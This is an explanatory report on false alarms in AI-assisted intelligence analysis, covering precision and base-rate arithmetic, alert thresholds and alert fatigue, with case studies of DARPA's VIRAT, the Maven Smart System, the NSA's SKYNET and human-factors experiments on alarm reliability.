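# False alarms, alert fatigue and explanations in AI-assisted intelligence analysis

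## What do automated flagging systems do in intelligence work?

Intelligence services and armed forces collect more video, satellite imagery, communications and text than their people can look at. An automated flagging system is software that searches this material and issues a flag, or alert, for each item that may deserve a person's attention. An analyst judges the flagged material and reports what it means, and somebody else, perhaps a commander or a minister, decides what to do about it. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes the analyst's job as "trying to find out stuff about the world" before deciding what to do next.

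### From sensor to report

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, describes a truck outside a disused community centre in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. The walk-through is set in a fictional town in a war zone, but Airwars says that advanced militaries already use the technology. A satellite photographs the town. A model, which is a program that has learned patterns from many examples, compares the photograph with earlier ones and computes a score for how unusual the change is. The software raises a flag if the score is above a threshold that somebody has set. Suppose the truck scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. It appears on an analyst's screen if the threshold is 0.8, but if the threshold is 0.9 it doesn't, and quite possibly no one ever looks at that part of the photograph.

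The analyst begins with triage, quickly sorting flags into those to dismiss and those to pursue. Dismissing this flag takes seconds, but pursuing it means pulling up older images, asking for a drone to fly over, checking whether other sources mention the building, and writing a report for a decision-maker, who may see only the conclusion. Martin (2026), in *Drowning In Data*, recommends that the US military divide the work this way, with software screening the bulk of the data and passing only cases above a preset threshold to people.

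The steps are much the same for other kinds of data, but the model scores different things and the analyst can check different things. With satellite images, the model compares still pictures of one place, and places change all the time for harmless reasons, such as the season, the light or a new roof. The analyst can often wait for another picture. Drone video is harder for the model because it has to recognise something that unfolds over several seconds, filmed by a moving camera. A flag on a live feed can lose its value within minutes, but the analyst can replay the clip to see what happened.

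Communications data records which phone called which, when, and where each phone was. In the Airwars story, the military draws a geofence, a boundary on a map, around the community centre, and an alert appears when a phone enters. Such an alert is rarely wrong about the phone crossing the boundary, but the analyst learns very little from it because dozens of people visit the centre every day. Text can be more informative, though often a machine has to translate it first. When the phone's owner sends a message, the software translates part of it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure, even though the phrase could just as easily refer to a boat or a shop as a rocket. The analyst can see the original message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

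### Detection and inference

Identifying a truck in an image is a detection, while concluding that the truck belongs to a missile unit is an inference. An analyst can check the detection by looking at the image again or asking a colleague to look. The image can't settle the inference, so the analyst also needs to know where the truck came from, who drives it and what it carries. Each of those answers may itself be an inference.

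Dstl makes a related distinction between puzzles and mysteries. New information can solve a puzzle, and people can check the answer. Mysteries grow out of human behaviour and may have no knowable answer. Dstl's example is a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. The missile truck falls between the two, because it either belongs to a unit or doesn't, but the analyst may never find out which.

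Drawing conclusions about people is harder still. In the Airwars story, software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying him as a member of the opposing army. About 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to that army. He made six calls to its members in two weeks, and cameras tracked him near one of its bases three times. All of this could also be true of a soldier's brother or the man who delivers bread to the base, so confirming each fact would not confirm that Christo belongs to the army.

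### Four outcomes and four terms

For any single item there are four possible outcomes. The examples here suppose a system that looks for missile launchers on roads.

| | A launcher is there | No launcher is there |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raises a flag** | Hit: it flags a launcher under a tarpaulin. | False positive, or false alarm: it flags a milk tanker. |
| **The system raises no flag** | Miss: a launcher drives past the camera and no flag appears. | Correct rejection: a bus drives past and no flag appears. |

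Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A lower threshold catches more launchers and more milk tankers.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If an analyst receives 50 flags in a shift and 4 of them show launchers, precision is 8 percent. Because launchers are much rarer than other vehicles, a system can classify nearly every vehicle correctly and still have low precision. Calculating precision requires finding out afterwards what each flagged item really was, which is feasible for trucks but sometimes impossible for a person's allegiance.

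Alert fatigue means slower, weaker or missing responses to flags after many that were false or unimportant. For example, after thirty flags for milk tankers, an analyst closes the thirty-first without opening the image and misses a launcher. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Christo's analyst, with three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Alert fatigue leads analysts to dismiss flags too readily, while automation bias leads them to accept flags too readily, and reducing one can worsen the other.

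An explanation accompanies a flag and covers why the system raised it or how much to trust it. An example is a note that the score is based mainly on the vehicle's length and number of axles.

### More footage than people can watch

ACLU's *Report Details Government's Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams* cites a 2010 article which reported that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded 24 years' worth of video in 2009, and which forecast thirtyfold growth. Showing 24 years of video in one year takes 24 screens running day and night, which a large military can staff. Thirty times as much would take 720 screens. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a case from around 2017 in which five people watched a screen of drone video all day and still missed a lot. At five people per screen, 720 screens would need 3,600 people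 on duty at every hour.

Satellites widen the gap. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. On that estimate, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 analysts. Analysts don't need to see every frame, but they don't know beforehand which ones matter, which is the case for having software screen the images first.

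### VIRAT: alerts on live drone video

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made an early attempt at automated flagging in March 2008, when it invited proposals for a *Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT)*. At the time, the military handled crowded urban scenes by putting more analysts on the same live stream. Each analyst watched one portion of the picture for a list of things and called out an alert on seeing one. DARPA wanted software to take over the watching. An analyst would set up an alert for a particular event, such as a car making a U-turn, and then do other work until it happened. A second mode would search thousands of hours of archived video for past instances of the same event. In both modes, the analyst's feedback on the results would help refine the system.

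DARPA's list of events for its VIRAT programme included digging, loitering, shaking hands, exchanging objects, opening a car boot and crawling under a car. The programme looked for activities because insurgents "look, dress and drive vehicles like those around them", as its manager, Mita Desai, said in Route Fifty's *New analysis tools help troops sift through mountains of video data* (2011). Desai gave the example of someone burying a roadside bomb. The software can detect the digging, but VIRAT left the analyst to infer whether the man was burying a bomb or a water pipe. The picture would often be of little help. Each pixel typically covered 20 to 30 centimetres of ground, so a person seen from above was about two pixels across the shoulders.

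From the start, DARPA asked for a low false-alarm rate on live video because responding to wrong alerts would cause "delays, extra work and frustration". It was less strict about archive searches, since software can rank the results as a web search engine does. The difference makes sense because a person can stop reading a ranked list at any point, whereas a live alert interrupts them. In 2011 DARPA moved to have Lockheed build VIRAT's code into several existing military video programmes. The Register's *DARPA says surveillance vid-search tool is ready for use* (2011) predicted that the public would not soon learn how well VIRAT performed.

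### The Maven Smart System in 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 with the similarly narrow task of using software to find objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main contractor. CSIS explains that "Maven" now refers to a broad Pentagon programme that includes target-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System (MSS) is the software platform where people see and use the results.

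MSS puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East used it with 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Models in MSS label possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. People remain responsible for validating the labels. On the same screen, a user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

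Automated flagging shortens the path from sensor to report, and the report may be just a click. The analyst may also be the operator, the person who works a sensor, weapon or monitoring system and acts on its flags. Palantir representatives told Janes, the defence publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the underlying software can run automatically from sensor to weapon once a human operator has approved the target.

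Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added to the platform later. A former technical chief of Maven quoted by CSIS said that they can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. This moves the software from detection towards inference. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also have the system produce target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance.

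That war began on 28 February 2026 and greatly increased the platform's use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credits MSS with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that another official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January. The campaign also hit a girls' school in Minab, though Klare found it unclear whether AI played any part. Stanley said MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). In late November, spokespersons for the office that runs MSS, now called the Super Intelligence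 Office, would not confirm who directs the programme, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

The best-known claim about MSS is that it lets about 20 people do targeting work that once took more than 2,000. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study says that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using MSS and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the Iraq war targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and is often considered the most efficient in American history. CSIS repeats the comparison. A architect at Palantir, the vendor, made it too, telling *The Register* in March 2026 that targeting would "normally" take 2,000 intelligence officers and "now that's 20", a quotation that *Integrated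 AI* reproduces.

The word "normally" goes further than the original. Probasco's team attended one exercise and interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system. The comparison is between 20 people in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets and 2,000 people in a war. It also doesn't show how many of the software's flags were right. CSIS says that MSS speeds up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but its figures cover only speed, volume and staffing.

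Probasco also reports that army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour with the system, counting both the targets that people choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

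## Why do accurate systems still raise mostly false alarms?

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on how many of the flags are wrong. When the target is rare, most of them usually are, because even a small error rate across the many non-targets can produce more false flags than there are targets to find.

### The precision formula

Three numbers determine precision. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are real targets.

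Suppose the system scans N items. Of these, N × base rate are targets, and multiplying that by the sensitivity gives the number of correct flags. The other N × (1 − base rate) items are harmless, and multiplying that by the false positive rate gives the number of false flags. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

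This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a launcher is flagged into the chance that a flag marks a launcher.

In an invented example, a system scans 1,000,000 vehicles in a day, and 100 of them are missile launchers. Its sensitivity is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 1 percent. It correctly flags 90 launchers and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 other vehicles. Its precision is therefore 90 divided by 10,089, or 0.9 percent. At two minutes a flag, checking them all takes about 336 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 42 analysts. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

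| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 337 |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 36 |
| The 100 launchers are among only 10,000 vehicles | 90 | 99 | 48% | 6 |

Precision barely changes if the software finds every launcher, but it rises about ninefold if the false positive rate falls by 90%. The last row uses the same software as the first, but on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. A vendor therefore can't promise a level of precision without knowing how common launchers are where the customer will use the software.

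Overall accuracy does not show this problem. In the starting case, the system classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99 percent and find no launchers. For half of its flags to be correct, the system would need a false positive rate of about 0.009 percent, or one false flag for every 11,000 harmless vehicles.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as an item. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. If the software judged each frame separately, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 2,600 false flags a day. Grouping neighbouring frames into a single event reduces that number.

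People tend to overlook the base rate when they estimate in their heads how likely a positive result is to be correct, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. A test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

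Axelsson's main subject is cybersecurity, where software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. A small office network might produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even if the software flagged all 20 and only one in every 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in every 1,000 harmless records, about 98 percent would be false. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in break-ins. Similarly, in aerial surveillance, more cameras film more milk tankers, but the number of enemy launchers doesn't rise with them.

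### How the costs of errors set the threshold

In the third row of the table, the false positive rate fell while sensitivity stayed at 90 percent, which takes a better model. Raising the threshold on the same model would also reduce false flags, but the model would miss more launchers, so somebody has to decide how many false flags to accept to find one more launcher.

If the model's score is a reliable probability, the decision has a simple form. Call the probability that a vehicle is a launcher p. Leaving the vehicle unflagged has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever p is greater than

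cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a commander considers missing a launcher 1,000 times as bad as wasting two minutes on a false alarm. The system should then flag any vehicle with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a launcher, including vehicles that are almost certainly harmless. A flood of false alarms can therefore result from the commander's priorities even when the system is working correctly.

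People who set the alert threshold are likely to lower it further because they fear missing a real threat. A missed launcher can kill people, and an inquiry may later find that nobody opened the image that showed it. A false alarm takes two minutes of an analyst's time and leaves little trace, and the analyst is often not the person who chose the threshold.

In the RAND study *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) measure the harm from false positives in analysts' time, but argue that any figure for the harm from a missed item is hard to defend. They instead calculate how many useful items analysts find in the time they have. They conclude that, under most conditions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analysts can review.

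In the million-vehicle example, ten analysts working eight hours each can check 2,400 flags. If the system raises 10,089 flags in no particular order, they check 24 percent of them and find about 21 launchers. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.1 percent but also cuts sensitivity to 60 percent. The system then raises about 1,060 flags, and the analysts check them all in about 35 analyst-hours and find 60 launchers. The software misses four times as many launchers at the higher threshold, but the analysts find nearly three times as many. This comparison doesn't include any effect of false alarms on the analysts' attention.

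The simple cost rule goes wrong here because it counts each false alarm as only two lost minutes. When there are more flags than analysts can check, a false flag can also keep them from reaching a real one. Ranking flags by score helps because analysts can check the highest-scoring ones first. The threshold then matters less, since they work down the list until their shift ends.

Ish and colleagues also construct a case in which the less accurate of two systems is more useful. The better system can depend on how many analysts are available, so an agency that cuts its staff may need a new threshold or different software even if its targets haven't changed.

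### SKYNET: searching 55 million phones for couriers

SKYNET was a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. Its figures are public because Edward Snowden leaked *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides about finding people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

The software used metadata, which is call and location records without the content of the calls. Analysts computed 80 features of each phone's use and movements. Another presentation, described by The Intercept (2015), lists signs such as frequently swapping SIM cards, taking overnight trips, and receiving calls but never making any. The model then scored about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

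The analysts tested the model with seven phones of known couriers. They set one aside, trained the model to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

The slides give false positive rates at a threshold where the model misses half of the couriers. A simple method that compared each phone with the average courier wrongly flagged at least 20 percent of the random phones. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18 percent. After the analysts added more training examples from phone numbers in earlier intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

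That last figure depends on how a handful of phones scored. It amounts to 8 of the 100,000 random phones, and half of seven couriers is only three or four. One courier with different habits could have changed the figure by a large multiple. The model with the extra training examples also did slightly worse on another measure in the same table, a measure of how near the top of the ranking the model places the known couriers.

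A false-positive rate of 0.18 percent across 55 million phones means 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008 percent means 4,400. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) estimates that about 15,000 people would be wrongly identified, but it applies the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million, which the NSA did not scan. Precision also depends on the number of real couriers, which the slides don't give. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the model would find 50 of them and raise 4,400 false flags at the lower rate, so its precision would be about 1 percent. If there were 1,000, precision would be about 10 percent.

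The NSA's evidence of success came from the full scan, in which 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. But a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier, and The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service.

Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required the kind of travel and contacts that a courier might have. A slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. By his account he was a false positive, but the NSA apparently counted him as a success, since he already had a number on a terrorist watch list. More phone data would not have resolved the dispute, because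 it was about what his contacts meant.

SKYNET's best-known critic, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica in 2016 that SKYNET's results would be meaningless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the agency apparently never tested SKYNET on new data. The slides don't fully support that claim, because the analysts set each courier's phone aside before scoring it, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains.

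Ball's other objection is stronger. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. All seven phones belonged to couriers for the same leadership, and the analysts kept only the extra phones whose travel already looked "interesting". A courier who stayed at home and used a neighbour's phone would have been in neither group.

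Defenders of the programme relied mostly on how they expected the NSA to use it. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory and that human analysts made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". He shared the concern about the small training set. Chatham House says the model was not effective in its own right but showed that ordinary phone records have some predictive value. That seems right. Choosing 500 phones out of 55 million for a closer look is a reasonable use of such a model, but its score is very weak evidence that any one phone's owner is guilty. The NSA declined to answer detailed questions about how it used the results.

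### Why systems do worse in the field

SKYNET also shows how much a test result depends on the choice of harmless examples. In early experiments with the simple method, the miss rate and the false alarm rate were equal at 10 to 20 percent. The analysts then restricted the comparison to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and performance became "much worse". A courier is easier to distinguish from random phone users when many of those users live quite different lives.

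An image model learns from particular places, seasons and cameras, and a vehicle can look different in other conditions. Snow covers its edges and changes the background, and a forest road has shadows that a desert road lacks. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that performance outside the training conditions falls unpredictably and without warning, and that wrong outputs can still come with high confidence.

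In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test that had this problem, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another that looked almost straight down for several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 percent. Simpson said it failed because it had been trained on the wrong data.

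Calibration is the match between a stated confidence and how often the statement is right, and here it was very poor. Poor calibration also makes the alert threshold unreliable. An officer who sets the threshold at 0.8 expects at least four in five flags to be right, but flags scored 0.9 may be right only a quarter of the time. The analyst cannot tell from the score on the screen whether it is well calibrated.

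More training data from more angles would help, but the military often lacks it. Developers of driverless cars can easily film more pedestrians, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get, according to Defense One. A target's rarity therefore both lowers the base rate and leaves the model with few examples to learn from. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which may not resemble what the sensor captures in a war.

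A model that works well at first can get worse through concept drift, a change over time in what the observed features indicate. Suppose frequent SIM-swapping is a good sign of a courier until a phone company introduces cheap short-term deals. Thousands of ordinary customers then start swapping cards, and the model flags them. If the couriers learn about the surveillance and stop swapping, the model also fails to flag the couriers.

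When targets are rare, even a small drift in a system's error rate can make its alerts much less reliable. If the false positive rate in the million-vehicle example rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, overall accuracy falls only from 99.9 to 99.5 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. But precision falls from 8.3 to 1.8 percent, and analysts have nearly five times as many flags to check. Ish and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies keep collecting test data after a system enters service.

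In war, the enemy also deliberately changes what sensors pick up. Decoys cause false alarms, while camouflage mainly causes misses. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it more useful in large offensives against targets in the open.

### Published accuracy figures for Project Maven

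The early figures for Project Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. But a 2026 Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the project says special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. When they later used it, it spotted someone hiding in bushes during a live raid whom the human screeners had all missed, yet more than half of its detections were wrong.

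Both figures could be true if 80 percent is the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of real vehicles and people it recognised. Under the formula, a system can have high sensitivity and still have precision below 50 percent. The sources don't define "accuracy" closely enough to show whether the 80 percent figure is sensitivity.

According to Air Force Times, figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 show Maven correctly identifying objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The Kyiv Independent gives nearly the same numbers but describes them as rates for identifying a tank, with the drop to 30 percent occurring in snow. Neither account includes a false positive rate or a base rate, so readers cannot work out how many of Maven's flags were wrong.

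Ish and colleagues argue that matching human performance is the right standard in far fewer cases than it first appears. A program that recognises 60 percent of tanks could be valuable on footage that no one would otherwise watch, provided it doesn't overwhelm analysts with false flags.

Image recognition has improved since 2024, so these numbers are out of date, but Air Force Times still quoted them, along with the 2021 test, in its coverage of the Iran war in March 2026. That month, Bateman and Manson described key details of the military's use of AI in the war as largely hidden from the public. More is known about the volume of targets. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. With five times as many targets, precision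 must be much higher to keep the number of errors the same. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of 1,000 daily targets were correct, 400 would be wrong. Keeping errors at 400 among 5,000 targets would require 92 percent to be correct.

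## What do many false alarms do to analysts?

People change how they work when most flags are wrong. The calculations so far leave this out, using a fixed number of minutes per analyst and counting the last check of the day as being as good as the first. The change is usually called "alert fatigue", but the term covers at least five different things.

| | What happens | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
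| **Learned distrust** (the cry-wolf effect) | The analyst responds late or not at all. | Experience of wrong flags |
| **Response matching** | The analyst pursues about as large a share of flags as they expect to be right. | A belief about precision |
| **Overload** | Flags remain unopened at the end of the shift. | More flags than time, whether right or wrong |
| **Loss of vigilance** | The analyst notices less as the watch goes on. | A long, monotonous task |
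| **Rare-target effect** | The analyst looks at the image and doesn't see the target. | Targets that seldom appear |

Several of these problems can occur in one shift, but they need different remedies. Hiring more analysts relieves overload, but the new analysts may come to distrust the software as the old ones did. A rest break may restore vigilance but doesn't shorten the queue.

### Learned distrust and response matching

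In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 10 percent of the students answered either all of the alarms or none. The rest matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when half of the alarms were true, they answered roughly half.

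Matching works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 percent of alarms are true. A person who ignores them all makes the right decision 75 percent of the time. A person who matches by answering a random quarter of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If a miss is far worse than a wasted response, the best policy is to answer every alarm. An analyst who receives 50 flags a shift, 4 of them showing launchers, and opens 4 at random will find a launcher about once every three shifts.

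Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light when it classified one as faulty. The researchers kept the system's hit rate and false positive rate constant and varied only how many containers were faulty, so the alarms' precision was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

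In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them, and those whose alarms were right at least 70 percent of the time answered nearly all. At the low end, the averages resembled matching, which means answering alarms about as often as they are right, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all.

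Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring the alarms was a rational choice. The experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally, and the groups with low precision got more done on their other task. Apparent fatigue can therefore be a reasonable decision about where to direct effort, although it is dangerous if a miss leads to deaths.

### Alarms that people can check

Intelligence analysts can usually check at least the detection behind a flag by opening the image. In the second experiment, 80 students could make a similar check, using a display that took about eight seconds to use and was always accurate. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, the students checked most of them, and 98 percent of their decisions about alarms were correct.

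The checking took time from participants' other task. Those in the groups with precision of 50 percent or less completed about 61 orders for supplies, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 70 and 90 percent precision, participants showed mild over-acceptance. They more often acted without checking, and only 82 and 87 percent of their decisions were correct, a lower share than with less precise alarms.

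In the third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and little changed. In the fourth, the check was short again, but people had an additional task, and the cry-wolf effect returned. At 10 percent precision, they ignored most alarms. Low precision alone had not made people ignore alarms they could check, but low precision combined with a heavy workload did.

If that holds for intelligence work, the time available to check each flag matters as much as the number of false alarms. An analyst with 72 seconds per decision, the pace army leaders hope for with Maven, can open an image but can't wait for a drone to take another look. But the experiments are only a rough guide. In the first two, a block of trials lasted about 13 minutes, far less than a shift. The lowest precision in the experiments was 10 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the million-vehicle example.

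### Compliance and reliance

People depend on a flagging system both when it raises a flag and when it doesn't. Compliance means doing what a flag calls for, as when an analyst opens each flag at once. Reliance means staying relaxed while there is no flag, as when an analyst writes a report between flags and trusts the software to interrupt if something happens.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer, who proposed the distinction, argued that compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that really are harmless. When targets are rare, these two numbers are very far apart. In the million-vehicle example, fewer than 1 percent of flags are right, but more than 99.99 percent of unflagged vehicles are harmless, even though ten launchers pass unnoticed. On Meyer's account, an analyst in this example should doubt every flag and still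 feel at ease when none appears.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a fault that occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every fault but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

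False alarms reduced compliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. People in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance, and people with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

Dixon and colleagues' results for reliance did not fit the theory. In the seconds before any fault or alarm, the false-alarm group had an average joystick error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 among people with a perfect alarm or none. The false-alarm group should have steered well then, because their alarm caught every fault and they had no reason to look at the gauge before the alarm sounded. Apparently they kept looking anyway. They were also worse at detecting faults than people who had no alarm.

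Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons. The sound of the alarm may break people's concentration. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole system. Or people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster.

Other results conflict. Manzey and colleagues found that false alarms had no visible effect on reliance, though they had not designed their experiments to test for one. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested for it directly in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Manzey and colleagues count that study among the evidence that false alarms affect both compliance and reliance. The type of alarm may explain part of the disagreement, since Dixon used a spoken alarm that went off in 72 of 80 trials and Manzey used a silent red light. It is well established that false alarms reduce compliance,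 but whether they also reduce reliance seems to depend on the circumstances.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to surveillance work. Participants flew a simulated drone mission and searched the ground while an alarm monitored the aircraft's own systems. For some participants, the alarm was only 60 percent reliable and prone to false alerts. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks, as measured by eye tracking, but add that the experiment lacked the statistical power for strong claims. If the effect is real, false alarms from one system can make analysts miss something they would otherwise have noticed, either on their own or with the help of another system.

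### Targets that people rarely see

People overlook rare targets even when they search without software, so distrust of software can't explain every miss. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2005 experiment in which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe asked people to search mock X-ray images of luggage. When targets were less frequent, the searchers spent less time looking and missed more of them. In another of Wolfe's experiments, which elEconomista reported, 13 volunteers looked for guns and knives. They missed about 7 percent when half of the bags contained a weapon and had much more trouble when only 2 percent did.

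The effect is larger for extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes the psychologist Stephen Mitroff's analysis of data from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those appearing less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players were not trained screeners and had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so the gap may overstate the effect of rarity alone. Haste also explains some misses. People can catch some of the targets they have just dismissed if they can correct their last answer.

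Automated flagging should reduce the rare-target effect because it makes targets more common in what the analyst sees. In the million-vehicle example, launchers make up one in 10,000 of all vehicles but one in 112 of flagged vehicles. The second rate is still slightly under 1 percent, so an analyst could examine a correctly flagged image in good faith and dismiss it.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

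False alarms alone may not be enough to produce the cry-wolf effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic control facilities. These alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close to each other, and 47 percent of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

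Controllers follow the traffic continuously, so an alert often concerns something they already know about. Their situation resembles the experiments in which people could check alarms, except that the controllers had done much of the checking before the alert. An analyst who receives a flag from footage that nobody has watched has done none of that checking.

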